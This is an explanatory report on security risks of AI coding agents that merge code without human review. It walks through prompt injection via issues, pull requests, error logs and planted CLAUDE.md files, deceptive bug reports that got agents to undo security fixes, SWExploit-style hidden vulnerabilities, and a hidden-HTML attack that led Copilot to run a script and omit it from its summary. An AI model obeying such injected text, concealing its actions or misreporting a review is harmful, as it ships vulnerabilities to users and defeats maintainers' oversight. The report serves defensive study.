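# Security risks of AI coding agents that change repositories without human review

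## What an AI maintainer does and whose text it reads

Most software projects keep their code in a repository, a shared store of files and the history of every change to them. A project's maintainers are the people who read bug reports, decide which bugs to fix, check fixes that others submit, and publish new versions. An AI maintainer is an AI agent that does this work and has permission to write to the repository. Some projects merge the agent's changes into the main version of the code without human review, which means that no person reads a change between the request that prompted it and the merge.

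The security problem begins with who writes the requests. Nearly all the research concerns GitHub, the code-hosting platform, where agents routinely read strangers' text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) compares two kinds of text there. A project's maintainers write its README, the introductory page, which visitors' agents read. Anyone with an account can write in the project's issues, which are read by the maintainers' own agents, the ones with power over the code.

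### From bug report to release

Suppose a library that reads configuration files crashes whenever a file is empty. A user who runs into the crash opens an issue, which is a bug report or request. Anyone with an account can usually open one on a public project.

Filing the issue starts a workflow, an automated job that the platform runs when something happens in the repository, such as a new issue or comment. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how workflows run. The project stores files that define them. Each job runs on a runner, a temporary machine that fetches a copy of the repository and receives a token, a credential that lets a program act on a repository, a package registry or a paid service. With the repository's token, a program can post comments, apply labels and, if the project allows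 it, push code. The runner often holds other credentials too, including at least the key for the paid language model.

One step of the workflow starts the agent. The agent's harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and enforces its permissions. The harness gives the model the issue's text and the project's instruction file, often called CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which explains things like how to run the tests. The model requests the relevant source file, finds a function that assumes there is at least one line of text, and writes a correction. The correction goes onto a branch, a parallel line of changes that leaves the main version unchanged for now.

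The runner then executes the tests, which are small programs that check whether the code still works. It usually has to install the outside code that the project downloads and uses, called its dependencies, before the tests can run. As a result, software written by people with no connection to the project runs on the same machine as the agent.

The agent next opens a pull request, which is a request to merge a set of code changes. The change must then pass the merge gate, the condition for entering the main branch. A project can require passing tests, approval from a second AI agent, or approval from a named person. This library requires only passing tests, so the agent merges its own fix. Another workflow builds a new version and uploads it to a package registry, the catalogue from which other projects download their dependencies. Programs that depend on the library run the new code after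 their next update, including programs whose developers never heard of the empty file.

Many projects give an agent only part of this work. Nakibly and Babo distinguish agents that sort new issues, agents that comment on pull requests, agents that run inside a workflow with access to a command line and the workflow's secrets, and coding agents that implement changes. An agent that sorts issues reads a lot of text from strangers but needs few permissions. An AI maintainer reads that text too, and also has the broad permissions needed to write and merge code.

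### Why owners and strangers share one input

An agent rereads the issue as it works. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing a folder or running a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, which can take hundreds of calls. Everything that entered early stays in the input unless the harness condenses the conversation to save space, so a sentence from the stranger's issue can still be there when the model decides whether to merge.

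In Codex, the harness gives every item of the initial prompt a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the model may misjudge these roles. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that language models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source, because everything ends up in one sequence of tokens (here, numerical fragments of text, not credentials). Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

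Project owners often make it even harder for an agent to distinguish their instructions from a stranger's text. Wang and colleagues examine a workflow from OpenAI's own Codex repository that used an agent to choose labels for new issues. The workflow pasted each issue's title and body into the same prompt as the maintainers' instructions, and its settings let any user trigger the agent. Because both texts arrived in one message, the maintainers' instructions had no higher priority than the stranger's text. A later step then applied whatever labels the agent had returned.

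Outsiders' words can also reach the agent through a tool's output. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked real GitHub workflows in their own repositories. In one attack, they added a test whose failure message contained what looked like deployment steps, and a workflow for repairing failed tests passed the raw log to Claude, Anthropic's model. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, the agent moved the label that marks an official version to new, unreviewed code. When the researchers tried the same attack from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository, the workflow never started, because it checks a field that GitHub leaves empty for forks. The log could therefore carry instructions to the agent, though GitHub's handling of forks happened to block this attack from outsiders.

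### Who approves the run, and who approves the merge

Projects differ in whether and where a person steps in. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve a workflow run from an outside contributor before any job starts. Isbarov and colleagues point out that withholding approval stops every attack they studied because the agent never runs, but granting it restores the full exposure because approval doesn't restrict the agent or sanitize the text it reads. Reading the text before approving is only a partial check because GitHub doesn't display everything the agent receives.

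In a second arrangement, the agent works unattended and a person approves the merge. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a study of execution logs, reports that developers commonly start each coding agent task themselves and review the proposed change. GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows start on a schedule or a repository event without a person, but they can still produce pull requests for someone to review. Review protects the main branch but comes too late to stop anything that happens during the run. Isbarov and colleagues note that an agent without permission to merge can still disclose credentials.

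Finally, a project can drop both approvals, so that nobody approves the run or the merge. A team at the software company StrongDM did this with a rule that humans must not review code, as Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. This report is about projects that work this way.

In some projects, a person is involved but does not read the change before it is merged. Suppose a maintainer reads a stranger's issue and tells the agent to fix it, and the agent then merges its own patch. The maintainer approved the run, but no one reviewed the patch, so it carries the same danger as any other unreviewed merge. The same is true when someone clicks the approval button without opening the changes, even though the platform records an approval. A person who reads the code after the merge but before the release may still protect users, though the main branch already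 contains the change.

### How common these agents are

Isbarov and colleagues report that in September 2026 GitHub's code search returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to the Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action. These actions are ready-made components that start an agent inside a workflow. The counts do not show how many of the projects merge changes without review, because a workflow that uses one of these actions may only label issues.

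*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) examined nearly 197,000 active repositories in early October 2026. Each had at least 300 commits (recorded changes), and they were selected regardless of whether they used agents. The study found 9,265 current workflows with strong evidence of a coding agent, in fewer than 4,600 of the repositories. Judging by the files, 38.4% of these workflows review code, 34.4% sort issues, and 5.7% (about 530) implement changes. Even the workflows that implement changes may only open a pull request that waits for a person to review it.

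The true number of agents is probably higher. Among newly detected workflows, the share that used a vendor's component fell from 73.9% in the second quarter of 2025 to 42.1% in the third quarter of 2026, so a search for those components misses more and more workflows. The sample also leaves out small projects, and an agent that a company runs on its own servers may leave no workflow file. The figures indicate that agents with access to repositories are in wide use and that most of the visible ones do less than maintain a project. Neither study measured how many agents merge changes without review.

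Ogenrwot and colleagues also found that 85% of the workflows triggered by an issue or comment restrict who can trigger them. This keeps many strangers from launching an agent directly, but it does not vet the text the agent reads. A trusted maintainer who runs the agent on a stranger's issue still gives it the stranger's text. Not all projects have this restriction. Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories and confirmed 496 flaws that an outsider or a contributor with few privileges could exploit.

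### The lethal trifecta, and the further danger of write access

An attacker could use an agent to steal data if the agent has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. His example from software development is a connector that let agents read public issues, access private repositories and create pull requests on GitHub. An attacker could use a public issue to make the agent copy private material into a pull request.

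An AI maintainer on a public project meets all three conditions in its normal work. It reads untrusted content in issues, and it can send data out by posting a public comment. The code is already public, so the private data worth stealing are mainly the credentials on the runner.

An attacker can harm a library's users through the agent without stealing any data. Suppose the agent has no internet access and never sees credentials because a separate program submits its changes. It can still weaken a password check and merge the change, and the project's next release will deliver the weakened check to everyone who uses the library.

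Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the trifecta's last condition from sending data out to changing state (altering anything outside the conversation) or communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent that meets this condition, processes untrustworthy inputs and has access to sensitive systems or private data should not operate autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition because the trifecta had left out some attacks on agents with tools. But he objected that Meta's scheme marked untrusted input combined with the power to change state as safe when private data are absent, although this pair can do harm by itself. He is clearly right about an AI maintainer, whose job is to change code in response to strangers' requests. It is less clear whether tests, scanners or a second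 agent can count as reliable validation. If they can, a project might satisfy Meta's rule without a human reader.

### Attack routes

Isbarov and colleagues distinguish two levels of trust. Text that a workflow inserts into the agent's task gets user-level trust, while an instruction file gets operator-level trust, as if the project's owner had written it. Anthropic's component explicitly tells the model to follow CLAUDE.md. Their experiments mostly concerned agents that review changes or sort issues, so the table's entries on harm to merged code are based on what an AI maintainer has permission to do. Nakibly and Babo found only 43 hidden attacks in roughly 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, but more than half of them targeted a maintainer's own agents. Their search looked for hidden text, so it could not find attacks written in visible text.

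| Route | Who can write the text | How much the agent trusts it | What harm can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue or comment | Usually anyone with an account | User level: part of the task | The agent merges a vulnerability that the report requested, leaks a token or reveals private repositories |
| Title or description of a pull request | Anyone who can propose a change, including from a fork | User level | The agent leaks a token, approves a flawed change or runs up a large bill for model use |
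| Instruction file inside a pull request | Anyone who can propose a change | Operator level, if the harness loads the file from the proposed branch | The agent leaks credentials or passes over a flaw that the file tells it to ignore |
| Code, tests and error messages | Anyone who can propose a change, where the workflow accepts changes from forks | No fixed level: the text arrives as material to work on or as a tool's output | The agent runs planted commands or marks unreviewed code as a release |
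| Another project's README, or a web page | That project's maintainers or the site's owner | Reference material that the agent looked up itself | The agent follows planted instructions while it adds or updates a library |
| Dependency and its setup scripts | The dependency's maintainers, or someone who has taken over their account | The model's trust may not matter, because the runner executes the code directly | The code steals tokens or alters what the project releases |

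## Bug reports that ask for a vulnerability

An attacker can get an AI maintainer to weaken a project's code by filing a deceptive bug report. Such a report describes a plausible, ordinary problem, but the attacker knows that the requested fix will create a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the program's owners never meant to allow.

Suppose a web application locks an account for an hour after ten wrong passwords. An attacker reports in an issue that customers who share a login keep getting locked out, and asks the project to remove the limit. The agent deletes the code that enforces the limit, runs the tests and merges the change. The attacker can now keep guessing passwords without being locked out.

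A deceptive bug report requests a code change that would introduce a vulnerability, such as removing a limit. Making requested code changes is the agent's job. A prompt injection, by contrast, contains a command unrelated to that job, such as an order to post the runner's credentials in a comment. Even a model that could perfectly tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's text would still have to decide whether removing the limit is a good idea.

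The attack also differs from a malicious pull request in that the project's own agent, not the attacker, writes the bad code. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2026) argue in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk in Language Model-Based Automated Program Repair* that bug reports suit attackers better because they are easier to mass-produce, face less scrutiny and can target many projects at once.

### A complaint about Django

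Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites, has a function called strip_tags that removes HTML tags from text. In 2025 Django's developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker slow the function down with text full of unfinished tags. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The fix rejects text in which a tag runs for 1,000 characters or more without closing and that stretch contains 50 or more opening brackets.

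Przymus and colleagues had a language model write a complaint about this fix. According to the complaint, the new check was "great for security" but caused errors on legitimate pages with long tags. It listed the lines to delete and suggested a setting to turn the check off as a fallback. Meta's safety filter LlamaGuard 4 classified the text as harmless, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classified it as suitable for automatic repair.

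SWE-agent, an open-source agent that repairs code from bug reports, then deleted the check. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, described the change as removing a "now-unused" search pattern, but the pattern was unused only because the same patch had deleted the code that used it. Copilot also generated three other comments but hid them because of low confidence. CodeQL, a scanner that searches code for known kinds of vulnerability, reported no problems.

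The complaint also wrongly claimed that any tag left open for a thousand characters causes an error, which the agent could have checked. It left out the second condition, the 50 opening brackets, which a long but otherwise normal tag would not have met.

### Fifty-one reports against one agent

The Django complaint was one of 51 reports that Przymus and colleagues generated with DevStral, a freely downloadable model small enough for a home computer's graphics card. An attacker can therefore run it without relying on a provider that might refuse the request. To attack a security fix, their program removed the tests and documentation from the fix's code change and gave the rest to the model. The researchers instructed the model to write like an annoyed developer in a hurry and to blame the fix for breaking something.

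The researchers filed the reports in their own copies of five Python projects (Django, Flask, pip, Requests and scikit-learn) and ran SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A security researcher and a penetration tester judged whether each patch achieved the attacker's goal. The agent produced a patch for all 51 reports, and 46 of the patches (90%) achieved that goal. Of 14 requests to undo a security fix, 13 succeeded.

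The 90% figure includes 13 nuisance reports that asked for pointless work, such as a file spelling out the digits of pi in English. These waste money and attention but don't add a vulnerability, so they don't meet the definition of a deceptive bug report. Of the other 38 reports, 33 (87%) succeeded.

The best input filter in the table is OpenAI's o4-mini, which read each issue before the agent did. The Copilot column counts patches that received any comment about security, including hidden comments.

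| What the report asked for | Reports | Attacker's goal reached | No new test failures | Flagged by best input filter | Copilot comment on security | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a known security fix | 14 | 13 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Add insecure code | 14 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Add test code that leaks secrets or lets outsiders run commands | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Make a realistic but useless change | 8 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
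| Do an unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 51 | 46 | 35 | 24 | 30 | 16 |

Tests caught reverted security fixes more often than they caught other patches. Only four of the 14 reverts caused no new test failures, compared with 35 of all 51 patches. Seven reverts failed the test suite outright, and three added failures but stayed within the number the project tolerates. Developers often add a test when they fix a vulnerability, which probably explains why removing the fix caused failures. A merge gate that required passing tests would have stopped at least half of the reverts, but none of the ten patches with malicious test code. Those patches can also do damage before any merge, because the runner executes the test code to check the patch.

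The sample is small and covers only one agent, so the percentages are rough. But the researchers developed their methods on Django, then applied them automatically to all five projects and counted every report, so the results do not depend on having happened to pick an easy target.

### What filters and automated reviewers caught

Filters built to detect prompt injection or harmful content caught few of the 51 reports. Meta's PromptGuard flagged three, IBM's Granite Guardian flagged five, and PromptGuard 2, LlamaGuard 3 and LlamaGuard 4 flagged none. This is expected because a complaint about error messages contains neither an injected command nor offensive material.

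General-purpose models did better when Przymus and colleagues asked them whether anything about an issue looked suspicious. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 12 reports and o4-mini flagged 24 (47%). When the models had to answer in a fixed format instead of free text, the counts fell to 10 and 18. Together, the filters flagged 32 reports.

To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the two general-purpose models on 100 past issues from the Requests project. Answering in free text, o4-mini flagged three and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 34. If attacks are rare, even o4-mini's flags would mostly be false alarms. With one attack per thousand issues, it would flag about 30 honest issues and catch the attack slightly less than half the time. An unattended project might still choose to ignore every flagged issue, which would leave three in a hundred honest users without a fix.

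CodeQL flagged none of the agent's 51 patches. Copilot made a security comment on 30 of them, but often among its low-confidence remarks, which GitHub hides until someone opens them. This happened for seven of the 14 reverted security fixes. At most two of the 14 reverts received a visible security comment.

A comment also doesn't stop a merge by itself. The study counts it as a detection on the assumption that a person will read and weigh it. Without human review, the merge gate would have to block every patch that has a security comment, even if the comment is hidden. The researchers did not measure how many legitimate patches that would block.

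On the same generous assumption, o4-mini and Copilot together caught 35 of the 51 attacks, and all the filters plus Copilot caught 37. The pair did better on the 38 reports that asked for a vulnerability, missing seven. Five of those seven asked to undo a security fix, and the test suite would have stopped two of those five. Three of the 14 requests to undo a fix would therefore have passed o4-mini, Copilot and the tests.

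Those reports came from an attacker who had not tried to evade the filters. A real attacker could test a report on a publicly available model and reword it until it passes before filing it. Przymus and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other in this way, and do not consider input filters sufficient protection.

### What each side pays

Generating one bug report cost about $0.0003. Checking it with o4-mini cost $0.0027, nine times as much, and running SWE-agent on it cost $0.87 on average, nearly 3,000 times as much. Przymus and colleagues conclude that attackers have the economic advantage.

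That is true of a flood of pointless reports. Ten thousand of them would cost the attacker about $3 and the project $8,700 if the agent worked on them all. The cost comparison matters less for vulnerabilities, because an attacker may need only one merged patch and a higher price per report would hardly deter them. Filtering already costs the defender less than $3 per thousand issues, but the filter misses half the attacks, and spending a little more on each check doesn't obviously solve that.

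### Hiding a vulnerability inside a real repair

A request to undo a security fix can fail because the resulting patch breaks a test. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWExploit, an attack program that avoids this by adding an invented second problem to a report of a real bug. The agent repairs the real bug, so the project's tests pass, and adds a vulnerability to solve the invented problem.

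SWExploit first looks for a place to put the vulnerable code. It reads the traceback in the original report, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed. It then runs the program on the input that caused the crash and records what kind of data each function receives. It keeps the functions that receive text, because an attacker can often supply text from outside. A language model then picks the most suitable function.

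Next, a language model writes a false error message, a short requirement and a script that supposedly reproduces the error. Together they suggest that the chosen function needs a helper that is missing from the project. The requested helper contains the vulnerability but runs its dangerous part only when the input starts with a phrase the attacker has chosen. The project's tests don't use that phrase, so they never run that part. Finally, SWExploit gives the rewritten report to an agent, checks the agent's patch and revises the report, up to ten times.

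The check tests whether the patch contains the vulnerable function and whether other code calls it. The second condition is essential because an attacker who sends input to the program cannot trigger a function that nothing calls. Chen and colleagues found that earlier attack methods, adapted to the same task, mostly produced such dead code and had success rates below 10%.

The researchers tested SWExploit on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs from Python projects, using three repair agents and five Claude and Gemini models in 12 combinations. Their main measure is the attack success rate among correct patches:

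attack success rate among correct patches = patches that fix the bug and contain a reachable vulnerability ÷ patches that fix the bug

This rate, the share of working fixes that contained the vulnerability, ranged from 71% to 91%. It is the relevant measure for a project that merges any patch that passes the tests. An attacker's chance of success on a single attempt is lower, because agents often fail to fix the bug. The combination of agent and model with the 91% rate fixed only 11% of the bugs, so about one attempt in ten produced a working fix with a vulnerability. The highest chance per attempt was about 39%, for SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which fixed 45% of the bugs and included the vulnerability in 87% of those fixes.

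These rates come from inspecting the code. When Chen and colleagues tried to trigger the planted vulnerabilities with handwritten inputs, they succeeded on 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the combination. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 45%. They call these success rates lower bounds because other inputs might have worked.

Another limitation is that the study used Bandit, a free scanner for Python code, to identify vulnerable functions. A project could therefore have blocked the patches that the study counted as successes by rejecting any patch that raised a new Bandit warning of the relevant kind. This rule would also have blocked legitimate patches that raise the same warning, and an attacker could choose a vulnerability that Bandit doesn't detect.

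Rewording the reports barely weakened the attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the success rate among correct patches fell from 80% to 76% when another model rephrased each report before the agent read it. The harm comes from the requested change, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. Rephrasing might stop an attack that relies on an exact string of characters.

SWExploit comes close to prompt injection in one place. The template for its reproduction script includes comments with instructions to activate the planted function and then remove the notes. An agent that ignored these instructions might resist some of the attacks, but the bug report would still contain the invented requirement, which reads like any other request for a repair.

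### Whether newer models resist

Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025. Models released since then are better at coding and security, so the success rates may be out of date.

A partial replication supports this objection. In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran SWExploit's reports on GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. Between 18.8% and 26.4% of attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the vulnerability. The agents fixed about 95% of these bugs, so the rate among correct patches was only slightly higher and still far below the 71% to 91% in the original study.

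The newer models may not be the only reason the attack succeeded less often in the rerun. The researchers had to reconstruct the original wording for four of the five kinds of vulnerability because it was unavailable. SWExploit also revises each report against a particular agent, and the rerun did not repeat that step for the new agents. When Trad and colleagues wrote fresh reports for their own benchmark, SWEADV, the success rate on the same three models rose to between 48.5% and 54.0%.

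Trad and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 206 reports that had fooled all three of the other models. In 85.4% of cases, it wrote a patch that passed the tests but contained the vulnerability. They suggest that better coding models might be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. The sample cannot show this because it contains only the reports that had worked best on the other models. Even if every untested report failed, about 176 of the benchmark's 750 reports, or 23%, would work on Claude Opus 4.5.

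Models from 2026 often refuse or resist open requests for a vulnerability, but disguised requests still work. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) splits each of 199 vulnerabilities into a sequence of three ordinary-looking development tasks. In one sequence, the agent adds a field for extra information to user accounts, then adds a way to edit it, and then fixes a bug that stops edits from being saved. After these changes, users can store any data in their own account records, and other code may later trust that data.

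Nine agents each built an exploitable vulnerability in 53% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 86% (GPT-5.3) of the sequences. When asked directly for the same vulnerabilities, two Claude models produced insecure code at most 1.9% of the time. Two OpenAI models did so 9.3% to 20.4% of the time, and in most of the other cases they wrote a secure version instead.

Steinberg and Gal assume that the attacker can add tasks to a company's internal list. A stranger on a public project would have to get three separate requests accepted, which might be harder. Steinberg and Gal also kept only sequences whose tasks looked like normal product work, so the rates do not apply to every set of three requests an attacker might invent.

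The newest models can also write insecure code without an attacker's bug report. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and tried Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on memory-safety tasks. Every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. When asked afterwards to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code, the agents found the vulnerability 69.9% of the time on average, so they could often recognise flaws that they had failed to avoid while writing.

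None of these later studies repeats the 14 requests to undo a security fix. Newer models might handle those better than the disguised tasks, because a complaint like the one about Django makes the security purpose of the unwanted code explicit. But projects sometimes have good reasons to change a security check, so a model that refused all such requests would be a poor maintainer.

### When an honest user asks for the same change

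Two people could send Django the same complaint, word for word. One might run a newsletter service whose customers paste in messy HTML, some of which the check rejects, while the other plans to attack websites that use Django. Only the attacker's report is deceptive, but the agent would write the same patch for both. Anyone could then exploit the restored flaw, including people who had never seen the issue. The decision to merge should therefore depend on the patch's effect, regardless of whether the person who reported the issue was honest.

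AI judges often look for bad intentions in the text of a request. Trad and colleagues sampled 600 attacks that AI judges had missed even though they were given the issue, the patch and a scanner's findings. In 359 cases, the judge had accepted the request as an ordinary bug or feature. In 161, the judge had looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent, which an attacker has no reason to provide.

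A persuasive explanation is no better evidence. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) describes pull requests in which a language model argued for undoing fixes to known vulnerabilities. In one, the model argued that a broken security control is worse than none because it creates false confidence. In another, it offered a formal proof that the attack was impossible. AI reviewers accepted both. An honest developer could make the first argument, and in some projects it might be right.

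Evidence about who filed a report comes from outside its text, but it is fairly weak. A long record of useful contributions makes an attack less likely, but many honest users only ever file one issue, and Przymus and colleagues note that attackers can buy fake identities. The agent must also get the author's identity from the platform, not from the wording of a comment. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could all mistake a stranger's comment for a maintainer's when the stranger imitated the structure of the surrounding data.

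The project learns more by reproducing the problem. The honest user can supply a newsletter that triggers the error, and the agent can run it through the function. If the error doesn't appear, the complaint is wrong and there is nothing to fix. But a careful attacker can find an input that the check rejects unnecessarily. Reproducing the error then confirms the complaint, but doesn't show whether removing the check is safe. The test must also run on a machine without credentials, because the example might itself be an attack.

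The repository's history records who added the check and why, so a program could use it to detect when a patch deletes lines from an earlier security fix. Przymus and colleagues propose a rule that the agent must never undo a fix for a listed vulnerability. The rule would catch the Django patch regardless of who asked for it, provided the harness enforces it and the agent cannot argue its way around it. In one case from *When AI Agrees Too Much*, the original change was labeled "CRITICAL SECURITY FIX", and the AI reviewer rejected the first attempt to undo it. The reviewer accepted the reversal after the attacking model described it as a repair for something the fix had broken. The history also doesn't help when developers closed a vulnerability without recording it as one.

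Trying the old attack on the new code is the most direct way to check whether the flaw has returned. If text full of unfinished tags slows the function down again, the patch has restored the flaw, whatever the author intended. The check requires the project to have kept a test for the original attack and to prevent the agent from changing that test in the same patch.

With such a test in place, the agent could look for a smaller change that solves the honest user's problem without helping the attacker. For example, it might let the newsletter through while still rejecting the text used in the original attack. A setting that turns the check off would be riskier, but if the check stayed on by default, websites that did not use the setting would remain protected.

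An attack like SWExploit's needs a different test because it adds new code and may not remove any earlier protection. The agent can check whether the reported error occurs in the untouched project. SWExploit's error message refers to a function that the project never had, and its reproduction script causes the error by first editing the project's code to call that function. Without that edit, only the real bug would appear.

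## Instructions hidden in issues, pull requests and project files

Prompt injection, unlike a deceptive bug report, makes an agent do something outside its job. Researchers call the attack direct when the attacker chats with the model, and indirect when the attacker's text is inside material the model is processing for someone else. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls the indirect form agent hijacking. AI maintainers mainly face the indirect form, because strangers can write issues, pull requests and files but usually can't chat with the agent directly.

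### How a stranger's sentence becomes a command

Suppose a stranger reports that a calendar library prints the wrong month. In the middle of the report, the stranger writes that project policy requires agents to list the runner's settings in their first comment. If the model follows this instruction, it returns a request to list the settings and then a request to post a comment. The harness checks whether the agent may use those tools and carries out the requests, because the agent is allowed both tools for ordinary repairs. The agent has then used its own access to the runner to post settings that the stranger had no permission to read.

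Conventional software can prevent data from being treated as instructions. When a shop's website looks up a customer, it can send the database the command and the customer's name separately, and the database will not execute the name, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data. It reads everything as a single sequence, including the roles that mark who wrote what. Training makes a model more likely to give those roles their intended weight, which lowers the chance that it follows instructions placed in data but does not guarantee that it won't.

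A blanket rule against following instructions in issues wouldn't work, because good bug reports contain instructions the agent should follow to reproduce the bug, such as installing a certain version or running the program on an empty file. The agent therefore has to judge whether someone who merely files a report is entitled to make each request.

### Text that only the agent sees

*Prompt injection engineering for attackers*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes a complete attack through an issue. It targeted GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which writes a pull request when a maintainer assigns it an issue. The researchers set up a small web application and filed an issue that praised it and asked for Spanish and French versions. The issue also contained several paragraphs that did not appear on the issue's web page.

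GitHub lets users format issues with some HTML tags, and the researchers looked for one that would hide text from people but not from Copilot. HTML comments failed because GitHub removes them before Copilot receives the issue. Another method left a suspicious blank space on the page. The researchers settled on the tags that web pages use to offer several versions of one picture. Text inside these tags didn't appear on the page, but Copilot still received it.

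Copilot receives an issue's title and description between tags that label them, and it cannot distinguish the real tags from ones a stranger has typed. The hidden text imitated a conversation in which the maintainer interrupted to add requirements and the assistant agreed to them. The researchers included the fake agreement to make a later refusal less likely.

One invented requirement was to run a script from the internet, supposedly a security check that would work only if the agent kept it secret. Copilot runs behind a firewall, but the firewall allows downloads from public GitHub repositories, where anyone can put a script. Copilot ran the script and opened a pull request that contained the translations but also changed the project's lock file, which records the exact version of each dependency and the address to download it from. One address now led to an altered copy of a genuine dependency.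 Once the project's new version was running, the attacker could execute commands on the server by sending it web requests.

A reviewer could easily miss this attack. The pull request did what the issue asked, and a translation feature plausibly needs a new dependency, so a changed lock file would not look suspicious. Trail of Bits notes that programmers rarely review lock files and even more rarely check every address in them. Copilot's description of its work might have revealed the attack, but the hidden text included an instruction not to mention the script.

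This is a single demonstration in a repository that the researchers controlled, so it gives no success rate, and the careless reviewer is hypothetical. But a project without human review would be an easier target, because the attack wouldn't depend on a reviewer overlooking the lock file. If nobody reads the issue before the agent does, the attacker can also write the instructions in visible text. A filter that removes undisplayed text would stop the hidden version of the attack but not the visible one.

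### How an unmerged file becomes the owner's orders

An agent gives an instruction file more authority than an issue, and Isbarov and colleagues found that a stranger can supply that file too.

For each run, the researchers' program created a new public repository on GitHub, installed a real workflow and opened a pull request or issue containing the attack. It waited for the workflow to finish, recorded the result and deleted the repository. The researchers tested eleven attack scenarios on agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the open-source project Cline), with five runs for each model. The attacks aimed to steal credentials, corrupt a code review, list the owner's private repositories or run up the bill for model use. If an attack left a trace, such as a credential in a comment, the program looked for it. If success meant that a review had missed a flaw, a language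 model judged the review and the researchers read every verdict.

The researchers ran 69 variants of their attacks on GitHub and in three simulators that other teams had built for testing agents. Fourteen worked on GitHub. The best simulator, AgentDojo, classed ten of those 14 as safe, and the other two missed all 14. The simulators lacked things that exist on a real runner, such as the file in which GitHub's standard download step leaves the repository's token. None of the three was designed for this setting, but a low success rate in a simulation is weak evidence that a real workflow is safe.

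The attack through an instruction file takes four steps:

1. A stranger opens a pull request that adds a file called CLAUDE.md.
2. The workflow downloads the project as it would look after the merge, so that the agent can examine the combined code. This puts the stranger's file in the agent's working folder.
3. The harness looks for an instruction file under the expected name and finds this one.
4. It loads the file as the owner's guidance before the model has read anything else in the pull request.

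The agent's harness loads the project instruction file before any maintainer has accepted it. It identifies the file by name and location, regardless of who wrote it or whether it is on the main branch. OpenAI's and Google's agents load AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md in the same way.

In one scenario, the pull request added a module that protects web forms against forged requests by checking a secret value that the site issued earlier. The check was labeled in a comment as always taking equally long, but it used the ordinary equality operator, which can stop at the first character that differs. Security code should use a comparison that does always take equally long, because an attacker who measures response times precisely enough may otherwise be able to work out the secret piece by piece.

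The same pull request added a CLAUDE.md file whose section on review scope included an instruction not to flag comparison operators in security code, because a separate security team would check them. Claude wrote in its review that the comparison was handled appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. In a run without the CLAUDE.md file, Claude flagged the flaw. A project that merges whatever its AI reviewer approves would have merged the flaw into its main branch.

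Withholding tools from the agent does not prevent this attack, because the agent runs no suspicious command and only leaves something out of its review. GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from workflows that outsiders' pull requests trigger. This keeps outsiders' code from stealing the secrets, but their text can still steer the agent, which is a trusted part of the workflow.

The researchers made one change that favoured the attacker, giving Google's workflow a different trigger that makes secrets available during pull requests from forks. The theft of the key for the Gemini model depended on this option, which Google documents with a security warning. The researchers ran the other workflows on GitHub as the vendors publish them.

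### The same attack by two routes

Isbarov and colleagues delivered the same instructions through the text of a pull request and through an instruction file. The table shows how many attacks worked on each model. Each attack on GitHub worked in all five runs or in none. The totals differ because some attacks did not apply to every workflow.

| Model | Attacks through issue or pull request text | Attacks through an instruction file |
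|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

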